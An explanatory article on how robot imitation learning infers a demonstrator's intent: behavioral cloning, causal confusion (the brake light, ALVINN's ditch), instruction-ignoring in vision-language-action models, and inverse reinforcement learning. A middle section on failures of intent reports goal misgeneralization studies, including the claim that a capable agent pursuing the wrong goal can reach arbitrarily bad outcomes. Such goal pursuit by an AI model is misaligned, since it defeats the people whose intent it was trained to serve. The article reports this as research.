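# Imitation learning from demonstrations: how a learner infers what the demonstrator meant, and what demonstrating costs

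## What does a machine learn from a demonstration?

Imitation learning trains a machine, most often a robot, on examples of a task. Typically, a person guides a robot arm through the task a few times, either by steering it with a control device (teleoperation) or by moving it by hand (kinesthetic teaching). A computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. A learning program turns these recordings into a controller, which should do the task on its own.

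Instead of demonstrating a task, engineers can write down an action for every state the robot might reach, but this soon becomes unmanageable. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which they write a formula that scores the robot's behavior and the robot finds behavior that scores well by trial and error. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), good scoring formulas are hard to design, optimization tends to exploit their flaws, and trial and error with a physical machine can be expensive or unsafe. Demonstrating the task is sometimes easier, but it is sometimes the wrong choice, for instance where a good simulator makes trial and error cheap or where the person demonstrates badly or inconsistently.

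Recorded demonstrations show what a person did on a few occasions, without any statement of the task. The learner has to work out from them what the person was trying to do.

### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

A demonstration is a recording of someone doing a task, usually a sequence of pairs. Each pair holds an observation *o* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took at that moment, so that a demonstration of *n* steps looks like this:

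(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, aₙ)

For a robot arm, the observation might be a camera image and the joint angles, and the action might be the speed at which each joint turns. A training set is a collection of sequences of these observations and actions. Sometimes each sequence comes with a description of its context, such as the task or the room.

The demonstrator can also be a program. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes how engineers train neural networks to imitate model predictive control, a method that chooses each move by solving an optimization problem. The network often runs much faster than the method it imitates. The optimization problem defines the task explicitly, so engineers can check the network against it, but they have no such definition when the demonstrator is a person.

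A policy is a rule that maps what the learner observes to what it does next, and it is what the robot finally runs. A reward function assigns a score to states or actions, so that doing the task well earns a high total. For a delivery robot, it might subtract one point for every minute on the road and a thousand for every collision.

The person who wants the task done is often an end user who is not a specialist in robotics or machine learning. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, use the example of a household robot to explain why such people matter to the field. Every house has its own layout and rules, such as never putting the red-handled knife in the dishwasher because it will rust. No manufacturer can program these in advance, so the people who live there need a way to teach them to the robot without writing code.

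The knife example also shows that a task is more than its end state. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it. From here on, the demonstrator's intent means the result the person wants, what matters on the way there, and what must not happen.

### A cup beside a bowl

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to make coffee. The arm has to pick up a cup from the kitchen counter and put it under the coffee machine. In every demonstration, a bowl happens to stand just to the left of the cup. The person ignores the bowl and would reach for the cup wherever it was on the counter. But the camera records both objects, and the recorded reaches fit "go to the cup" and "go to a spot just right of the bowl" equally well.

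Then someone puts the bowl away. What should the robot do?

A human onlooker would hardly wonder whether the cup or the bowl matters for making coffee, but a robot can get this wrong. When Dai and colleagues trained robots on this task with several existing methods, they found that a robot could learn to focus on the bowl instead of the cup, and could then no longer make coffee once the bowl was gone.

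What the robot does without the bowl depends on what it learned from the demonstrations. It may have learned only the motions, the path of the arm joint by joint. It then moves the same way regardless of the bowl or the cup, so it succeeds if the cup stands exactly where it did in the demonstrations and otherwise misses it. Or it may have learned the goal, a cup under the coffee machine, in which case it can use a path that nobody showed it. The right motions don't guarantee that the robot achieves the goal. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot washing a cup may make all the right movements and still leave it dirty, so cleanliness has to be tested separately.

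The learner might also pick up the reasons behind the actions, including which features of the scene the person was responding to (the position of the cup, and nothing about the bowl) and which constraints the person was observing. The person may have carried the cup upright because it might be full, or only out of habit, and the recording looks the same either way. Dai and colleagues distinguish between *what* the person does and *why*. The reasons, rather than the actions, carry over to a new scene. For example, "move to the cup" and "move to the right of the bowl" are both plausible goals that every demonstration achieves, so the learner can choose between them only if it knows which object mattered.

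Roboticists have long known that they must separate what is essential in a demonstration from what is accidental. Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, call this the problem of what to imitate. They distinguish it from how to imitate, which is the problem of reproducing a skill with a different body or in a different place. Their example of the first is a robot that learns to advance a chess queen from demonstrations that begin with the hand in different positions. The robot finds that only the motion in a plane defined by three chess pieces matters, and it is free to vary the rest. The usual method is to compare several demonstrations and treat whatever stays the same across them as essential. This is sensible, but it fails in the bowl example because the hand's position relative to the bowl also stays the same across all the demonstrations.

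### Two families of methods

Most imitation learning methods belong to one of two families. The first, behavioral cloning, treats demonstrations as worked examples. A model, now usually a neural network, learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation, and at run time the robot carries out the predicted action. The method is simple and widely applicable, but it has no explicit representation of a goal, so anything in the image that helps predict the action can influence the robot's movements.

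Inverse reinforcement learning infers the demonstrator's goal by looking for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behavior, then looks for a policy that collects a high total of that reward. Gammelli and colleagues compare it with behavioral cloning, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A behavioral clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and may fail at an intersection the expert never visited. An inverse method might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can use that preference to plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. In the kitchen, the same approach could infer a reward for holding the cup, and the arm would then reach for the cup wherever it stands. But the recordings also support a reward for being next to the bowl, so the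 method could equally infer that, and inferring the wrong goal wouldn't help.

### Factories, desktops and a van

Imitation learning was earlier called programming by demonstration. According to Billard and colleagues, it began to attract attention in manufacturing at the start of the 1980s, as a way to avoid the tedious and costly work of programming factory robots by hand. An operator steered the robot through a job. Software then split the recording into subgoals and simple point-to-point movements, which the robot played back. The field gradually moved from copying movements to generalizing across sets of demonstrations. The name changed as researchers borrowed from studies of imitation in animals and children.

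Between 1980 and 1984 Daniel Halbert built SmallStar, a simulation of the Xerox Star office computer that could record a user's actions and repeat them as a program. In *SmallStar*, his account of the system, Halbert describes a user who looks at a list of three files, A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, and deletes the first and the last. The user might have meant every file that ends in .BAS, every file that starts with A, or only the files that do both. The system records which files the user chose but not why, because the user made the selection in their head. Halbert argues that more examples may not help, since several rules may fit those too. So he decided against having the system guess from examples. Instead, SmallStar filled in a standard description of each object, normally its name, and the user could correct it on a form. In his trials, users found these descriptions easy to understand.

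The best-known early system that learned from a human driver is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on 1,200 simulated road images, each paired with the correct steering direction. The images took about six hours of computing time to generate. He later trained the network on a person's driving instead, as he describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network received the current camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, and learned to output the direction in which the driver was steering. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, it could drive the same road, and stretches that weren't in its training, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

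ALVINN also learned to rely on an incidental cue. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports a training run on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network learned the road easily and drove it well in one direction, but swerved from side to side on the way back. When Pomerleau examined the network's internal units, he found only weak detectors for the road and a heavy reliance on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The driver had been following the road, but the ditch ran alongside it and was easier to pick out in a small, blurry image.

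### The price of another demonstration

One way to address the problems with the bowl and the ditch is to give more varied demonstrations, moving the bowl around and driving the road in both directions. Pomerleau reached the same conclusion. But Goyal, Mooney and Niekum (2023) point out in *Language-guided Task Adaptation for Imitation Learning* that providing demonstrations is "often a cumbersome process". Demonstrations let a learner infer the demonstrator's intent and so learn a policy for the task, but each new task requires a new set, so the burden grows with the number of tasks.

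Their own example is a robot that has learned from a demonstration to go to one side of a table and should now go to the opposite side. A person could state the difference in one short sentence. Under ordinary imitation learning the person has to demonstrate again. Language is the more natural medium for non-experts, as Goyal and colleagues note, but it has the opposite weakness: the intricate details of a complex task are hard to put into words, and those are just what a demonstration conveys well. (They propose to combine the two, reusing an old demonstration and describing only what has changed.)

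Demonstrations run short even within a single task. Chernova and Thomaz call it impractical, and often impossible, for a teacher to show the correct behavior in every situation the robot might encounter. The teacher must therefore choose which situations to show, and choosing well requires knowing what the learner is likely to get wrong. The person in the kitchen left the bowl where it was because they never thought about it.

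### Failures of skill and failures of intent

A robot that learns from a demonstration can fail in two ways. In a failure of skill, it attempts the right task but does it badly, as when it reaches for the cup and knocks it over. In a failure of intent, it performs the wrong task competently. For example, it may move smoothly to the bowl's new place at the other end of the counter and close its gripper precisely, just to the right of the bowl, where there is no cup.

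The clearest experiments on the second kind come from reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a score rather than from demonstrations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which it runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent meets their formal criterion if it scores low in the new environment and its behavior there is still better explained as pursuing some reward than as the output of a policy that wasn't optimized for anything.

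The agent in that experiment was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin and for nothing else, but it still learned "go right", because going right always led to the coin in training. An imitator is arguably worse off, since it does not even receive a correct score. The same kind of remedy seems to apply to both. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. A few demonstrations with the bowl somewhere else might help in the kitchen too, but the 2 percent figure comes from a computer game with automatically generated levels, so it can't tell us how many demonstrations a person would need to give.

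Failures of competence and failures of intent need different fixes, and fixing one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans ahead, using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them. Better predictions should make the system less clumsy, but if the scoring model is biased, they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues consider failures of intent potentially more dangerous because incompetence causes accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

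It is not always clear whether a machine has learned the wrong task or is doing the right one badly. ALVINN stayed on the road on its return trip, so in one sense it was doing the right task badly, but it did so because it had learned to look for the ditch. The outcome alone may not distinguish the two either. Gao and colleagues discuss a gripper that closes without securing a cup, and list possible causes: the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable, or the movement came too late. These are all failures of skill, but a robot that was aiming at the space beside a bowl would also end up with an empty gripper, and a simple success rate would count both as the same failure. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to move the bowl, leave the cup where it is, and watch where the gripper goes.

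## Why does a learner that copies actions pick up the wrong cue?

Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call it the most widely used way to learn from recordings alone. It needs no reward function, simulator or further help from the demonstrator. It also doesn't model the demonstrator's intent, which leads to many of its typical errors.

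### Learning by prediction

For each recorded observation *o*, a neural network assigns a probability, p(a | o), to every action *a* the robot could take. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as small as possible:

−log p(a₁ | o₁) − log p(a₂ | o₂) − … − log p(aₙ | oₙ)

Each term is the negative log-probability of one demonstrated action. It is small when the network gave that action a high probability. Suppose a robot can go left, right or straight, and the demonstrator went left. The term is about 0.1 if the network gave "left" a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The joint speeds of a robot arm can take any value, so engineers often minimize the squared difference between predicted and demonstrated speeds. This is equivalent to minimizing the negative log-probability if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

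No term in the cloning loss refers to the task. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the engineer wants a policy that collects a high reward when it runs, but cloning maximizes the likelihood of the recorded actions. The policy captures the demonstrator's intent only if it uses the right cues. A policy that guides the hand by the position of the cup has captured that intent, but one that guides it by the position of the bowl can reach the same low loss without capturing it.

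The sum also covers only situations that the demonstrator got into. A robot running its own policy gets into others.

### How small errors grow

Each action affects what the robot observes next. If the robot steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from an angle that never appeared in the demonstrations, and the robot's next prediction is likely to be worse. This difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and here the robot's own mistakes cause it.

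*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a clone can do than its demonstrator. Suppose the clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters, the task takes T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The clone has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and may do everything wrong for the rest of the task, which is at most T steps. The extra penalty is therefore at most T × ε × T, or T²ε. For some problems, it does grow with the square of T.

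If ε = 0.01 and T = 100, then T²ε is 100. That is also the highest total cost possible over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing for a clone with 99 percent accuracy. If each slip affected only its own step, the expected number of mistakes would be 1. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula for a sequence-prediction problem where mistakes carry over. It fits a case in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to reverse it, and with the same numbers it gives about 29 mistakes.

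Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), begins with ordinary cloning. The robot then runs the cloned policy, and the expert gives the right action for every situation the robot reached. The engineer adds these answers to the data, retrains the policy on everything, and repeats. The policy therefore also learns from situations that its own mistakes lead to.

DAgger's bound on the extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound in the example is 1 mistake instead of 100. But u can be as large as T when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a glass, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

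DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and can name the right action in situations the learner got into. As Foster and colleagues note, this can be costly or infeasible. DAgger also wouldn't necessarily help with the bowl in the kitchen. The robot's mistakes move its arm but don't necessarily move the bowl away from the cup, so the expert's answers may still fit both cues.

Ross and colleagues take the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues later studied how well a clone does after *n* demonstrations, and proved that cloning with the log-probability loss can keep the clone's total shortfall relative to the expert proportional to T rather than T², which matches the best known guarantee for DAgger. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one policy applies at every time step, and that the network can represent the expert's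 policy. If the expert sometimes acts at random, quadratic growth can return. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks, after they put rewards on a common scale.

Continuous actions, such as joint speeds, can be much harder to copy. A clone can often match an expert's choice between left and right, but it can't match a real number exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some systems the clone's error in use exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out on their own.

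The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections steady that system but would destabilize the other. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that does imitate them will turn small errors into large ones in at least one system. In a simulation of such a system, random commands caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

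The theorem applies to policies that choose one action at a time by a smooth rule, with at most a fixed amount of noise. Many current robots instead commit to a short run of actions at once (action chunking) or draw their actions from a learned distribution, as diffusion policies do. Both approaches reduced the error in the simulation. Simple cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread out enough, so a demonstrator who repeats the same tidy motion may give worse data than one who varies it. But if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in the error.

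### The brake light

Compounding error explains how a clone ends up in unfamiliar situations. Its actions there depend on the cues it learned, and some of those cues stop predicting the right action as soon as the clone takes over from the demonstrator.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images showing the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well. The network with the dashboard learned to brake when the light is on. That rule was almost always right while a person was driving. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network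 following that rule never starts braking.

De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion. The policy relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's actions rather than on what caused them. The ditch that misled ALVINN is another example, but it was part of the landscape, whereas the brake light comes on because of the driver's own previous action. Traces of earlier actions are common in recordings of any activity that unfolds over time, because each action changes the next observation and people tend to continue what they are doing.

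To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained clones on standard control problems and Atari games, with and without a record of the demonstrator's previous action. In the games, they showed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both kinds of clone predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The clones without the number approached the demonstrator's score as they were given more demonstrations, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the clones that saw the previous action predicted the held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

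They found the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, which used the realistic streets of the video game GTA V. Wang and colleagues trained two networks and gave only one of them the car's recent path as an extra input.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
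| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

An engineer who chose between the two networks by their predictions on held-out recordings would have picked the worse driver. The collision counts vary a lot between runs, and the table doesn't identify which cue the network wrongly relied on. But overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the network with history did better on recordings it had not trained on.

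De Haan and colleagues propose experimenting as a remedy. Suppose a scene consists of *n* factors, such as a pedestrian, a brake light and the car in front. Each either influences the driver or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs, which is 8 for three factors and more than a billion for thirty. They train a single network that can choose actions using any subset of the factors, rather than a separate policy for each graph. During training, they hide a random subset of the factors from the network and indicate which ones are missing.

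Then they search for the right subset by intervention. If an expert is available, the program finds situations where the candidate policies' actions differ most, and the expert says what to do there. A policy that relies on the brake light will act differently from one that relies on the pedestrian when a pedestrian steps out and the light is off, and the expert's answer supports the second. If there is no expert but the environment provides a score, the program runs the candidate policies and favors the subsets that score well. De Haan and colleagues report that their method needs far fewer expert answers than DAgger, since each answer only has to help narrow a limited set of explanations.

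Either way, the learner gets information that isn't in the recordings. The method also depends on dividing the scene into separate factors, which is hard to do with a camera image.

### Copying the last action

Wen and colleagues argue that many reported cases of causal confusion come from a single cue, the demonstrator's previous action. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at the step where the driver switches, so it predicts a 100-step recording with 99 percent accuracy. If that policy controlled the car, however, it would keep repeating its own braking and never move off.

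Even without a brake light or a printed number, a clone that sees the last two camera frames can work out what the driver just did from the difference between them. Engineers add earlier frames because a single frame doesn't show how fast the other cars are moving, but those frames also reveal the driver's previous action.

Wen and colleagues tested whether clones copied their own previous actions in six simulated robot control tasks. For each policy, they trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. A clone that copies itself should be easier to predict this way than the expert, and in all six tasks the clones were. The prediction error for the clone was about a third of the expert's for a simulated running animal and less than a thirtieth for a humanoid. More predictable clones tended to earn lower rewards, and some clones controlling the running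 animal never started to run.

The previous action often helps determine the next one, so deleting all information about it would remove too much. Wen and colleagues therefore add a second network that predicts the previous action from the policy's internal features and the current action, and they train the policy to make those predictions fail. This mainly removes information about the past that isn't needed to choose the current action. The method requires no expert and no trial runs, and it improved performance in their tests, but the engineer has to know in advance which cue is misleading.

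### When the instruction makes no difference

Many newer robot policies receive an instruction along with the camera images. To build a vision-language-action model, engineers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it further on demonstrations, each labeled with an instruction such as "put the spoon on the towel". This extra training is usually still behavioral cloning, so even though the instruction states the goal, the model learns to use it only to the extent that it improves the prediction of actions.

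Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how much three such models depend on their instructions. They first deleted the instructions from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. They then built LIBERO-CF, which keeps the familiar scenes but changes the instruction to a different task that is possible in them. The table gives average success rates in percent.

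| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT still completed more than two-thirds of its tasks with no instruction. When given a new instruction, it almost always failed at the new task and usually completed the old one. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the scene is always the same and only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. Without an instruction, all three models succeeded at these tasks in only about 3 to 10 percent of trials.

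Part of the failure on new instructions could be a lack of skill, because some of the new tasks involve objects that the models had never handled. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task required but kept the new instruction. Average success on these tasks rose from 20 to 40 percent, so the models could do some of the new tasks but had gone for the familiar object when it was there. The remaining failures suggest that the models also lacked skill. Grant, Zhao and Wang, in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also report that vision dominates, after examining the internal workings of three robot policies in more than 25,000 trial runs.

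### How much is an instruction worth?

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, use information theory to explain why training permits this. Let *v* be the camera image, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action. The conditional entropy H(a | v) measures the uncertainty about the action that remains once the image is known. It is also the lowest average loss that a policy can reach from images alone. With the instruction as well, the lowest possible loss is H(a | v, ℓ). The difference between the two is the most that the instruction can contribute to training:

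I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is symmetric: the instruction reveals as much about the action as the action reveals about the instruction. It can therefore also be written as

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

The last term, the uncertainty about the instruction once the image and action are known, can't be negative. So the difference is at most H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given only the image. If the scene nearly determines the instruction, this is at most some small number δ, and

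H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(a | v) ≤ H(a | v, ℓ) + δ

A policy that ignores the instruction can thus come within δ of the best possible loss.

In the limiting case, every scene comes with exactly one instruction. Then H(ℓ | v) is zero, and a policy that ignores language can fit the demonstrations as well as any other. Suppose every recording with a mug on the counter is labeled "make coffee". A robot that makes coffee whenever it sees a mug will match all of these recordings. If someone then asks it to put the mug in the sink, it may make coffee, because its training never penalized ignoring the instruction.

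A few recordings with a different instruction change little. If 99 of 100 recordings in a scene carry one instruction and the last carries another, H(ℓ | v) is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. An even split also helps less than it seems to, because the policy makes a prediction for every frame. Once the demonstrator's arm is halfway to the mug, the image alone shows which task is under way. The words add information only in the early frames, before the two tasks diverge.

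The bound shows that ignoring the instruction raises the loss only slightly, but not that a network will ignore it. Xu and colleagues argue that a policy that uses only images is simpler, so training tends to find it first, especially when the part of the model that produces actions starts from random values. They therefore train that part on images and actions alone, and add language afterwards. Once the policy has learned everything it can from the images, language is the main way left to reduce the loss. On a set of LIBERO tasks with swapped objects or changed instructions, their best version averaged 27 percent success, against 11 percent for π0.5 and zero for π0. By their bound, though, the remaining gain from language is at most δ, so this training order can't make up for demonstrations in which the instruction hardly matters.

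Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *JEPA-WAM* that the same problem affects world action models, a newer design that learns to predict future video as well as actions. They built 11 real-robot test tasks that share the same objects, containers and movements, so that a policy needs the instruction to know which task to do.

### Breaking the link between scene and task

One solution is to collect demonstrations in which the scene doesn't reveal the task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, using a real robot arm with two cameras. They trained π0 on one task seen from the first camera and another seen from the second, then swapped the cameras. The model succeeded in only 20 percent of trials, and often did the task it had been trained on from that camera instead of the one in the instruction. They rated this tendency at 0.6 on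 a scale where 0 means no reliance on the camera.

Then they added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. Each of the original two tasks was still recorded from only one camera, but the camera angle no longer determined the instruction. Success on the swapped test rose to 75 percent, and the rating for reliance on the camera fell to 0. Creating artificial images from the missing angles helped less, raising success to 55 percent and lowering the rating to 0.15.

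The same problem can arise when researchers pool recordings from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings, and found that each of its datasets has little variety and overlaps little with the others. A policy can often use the background to identify which dataset a scene resembles, and guess the task from that. When the researchers told three models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

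More variety in the demonstrations does not always help. In one simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. Success on the swapped test dropped to zero because every new angle was another reliable sign of the task. Moving the camera between tasks can therefore do harm, but moving it between repetitions of the same task should help.

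Fang and colleagues found that a few extra demonstrations can help. They trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene, plus zero, one or two of each alternative task. In 40 trials, ten on each of four alternative tasks, it succeeded 3 times with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 times with one of each, and 22 times with two of each. They also developed a method that needs no new demonstrations. It compares the actions the model predicts with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. In simulation, this raised π0.5's success rate on new instructions from 13.2 to 16.8 percent. The rate reached 21.7 percent when a separate model, trained without language, made the prediction without the instruction.

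Whether a model takes the shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each recorded from its own camera angle, and swapped the angles for the test. π0 attempted the task that had been paired with the angle in training in 99 percent of trials, and π0.5 did so in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, although it completed the right task in only 10 percent of trials. Replacing only SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language part could make it take the shortcut, and choosing a part with better scores on general benchmarks didn't prevent this.

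Their remedy, task scrubbing, resembles the one Wen and colleagues used against copycats. A small classifier predicts the task from the model's visual features, and training keeps changing those features to make the predictions wrong. The features become an unreliable guide to the task, so the model relies more on the instruction, which stays the same. With scrubbing, π0 stopped taking the shortcut, and its success rate on the swapped test rose from 0 to 48 percent. SmolVLA's rose from 10 to 73 percent.

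The results for π0.5 were less consistent. Two of three training runs succeeded, but the third still took the shortcut about 90 percent of the time, and average success on the unswapped tasks fell from 66 to 45 percent. On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues trained a SmolVLA variant to put a cup on the left or right, with the cup's color and the background always matching the side. In every swapped trial, the model followed these cues without scrubbing and the instruction with it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict features of the future scene that don't depend on the camera angle, and raised success on a similar swapped-camera test from 0 to 58 percent (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*).

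Task scrubbing has so far been tested with only two tasks at a time. It also has a setting that controls how strongly training disrupts the visual features, and the right value differs between models and tasks. Gerigk and colleagues chose the value by checking performance on the swapped scenes, which required knowing which cue to swap. They say that finding a reliable way to choose it from ordinary training scenes is an open problem.

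## How does a learner infer a goal or reward from behavior?

Inverse reinforcement learning, unlike behavioral cloning, searches directly for the demonstrator's goal. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it. Given a record of an agent's behavior, a record of what the agent sensed, and a model of the environment, the learner has to find the reward function that the agent is optimizing.

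Most methods work in a loop:

1. Propose a reward function.
2. Compute what a good actor would do to collect a high total of that reward.
3. Compare this behavior with the demonstrations.
4. Revise the reward to shrink the difference, and start again.

Suppose the learner in the kitchen first guesses that the reward is for saving energy. The best plan under that reward is to leave the arm where it is, but the person in the recordings moved it across the counter, so the guess must be wrong or incomplete. A reward for having the gripper at the cup fits better, because planning with it produces a reach like the recorded ones. The main methods differ in how they compare planned behavior with recorded behavior, and in how they choose when several rewards fit.

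### Making the demonstrated action the best one

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward that follows if the demonstrator takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on as usual. Later rewards count for less: a reward *t* steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If *a\** is the action the demonstrator takes, then for every state and every alternative action

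Q(s, a\*) ≥ Q(s, a)

Any reward function that satisfies all these inequalities explains the behavior. Unfortunately, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them too, since every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added preferences. In the version that Parr (2024) teaches in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, the program looks for the reward function R that maximizes

Σₛ [Q(s, a\*) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

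where the maximum covers every action except *a\**. The first sum is large when the demonstrated action beats the best alternative by a wide margin. The λ term favors rewards that are zero in most states. The program also needs a cap on the size of R(s), because otherwise it could widen the margin forever by doubling every reward.

Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms require the demonstrator's complete policy, which a handful of recordings can't provide because they don't show what the person would do in states that never came up.

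### Matching feature totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a method that could learn from a few recorded demonstrations. Their example is highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance to other cars, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other things. They could both drive competently but didn't believe they could write down a reward function for driving well.

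In their method, an engineer lists features φ₁ to φₖ that might matter, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has hit another car. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights are unknown:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

A policy π accumulates a certain total of each feature on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The expected reward of a policy π is then w · μ(π), the sum of its feature totals, each multiplied by its weight. So a policy with the same feature totals as the demonstrator earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. If the two sets of totals are within a distance ε, the expected rewards differ by at most ε, as long as the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

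The program starts a list of policies with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε. An engineer can then pick a policy from the list, or mix several by drawing one at random at the start of each run. The number of demonstrations sufficient for the guarantee grows with the number of features, not with the number of states.

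To test the method, one of the two drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. In the "nasty" style, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in collision 11.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for the learned driver.

In demonstrations of two other styles, the driver spent 6 percent of the time in collision. In the first, the driver stayed off the road on the right but came back onto it to hit cars. In the second, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting any in the way. The inferred weight on collisions was 0.108 for the first style, larger than the weight on any lane. For the second it was 0.009, against 0.81 for the middle lane. The collision rate couldn't separate the two intentions, but the driver changed lanes to cause a crash only in the first style. Abbeel and Ng's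 theory guarantees nothing about the weights, though they found that the values generally made intuitive sense.

The guarantee applies only to the policy's score in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. In the kitchen example, the total time near the cup equals the total time beside the bowl in every recording, so the learner can't tell which one the demonstrator wanted, and the guarantee no longer helps once someone moves the bowl.

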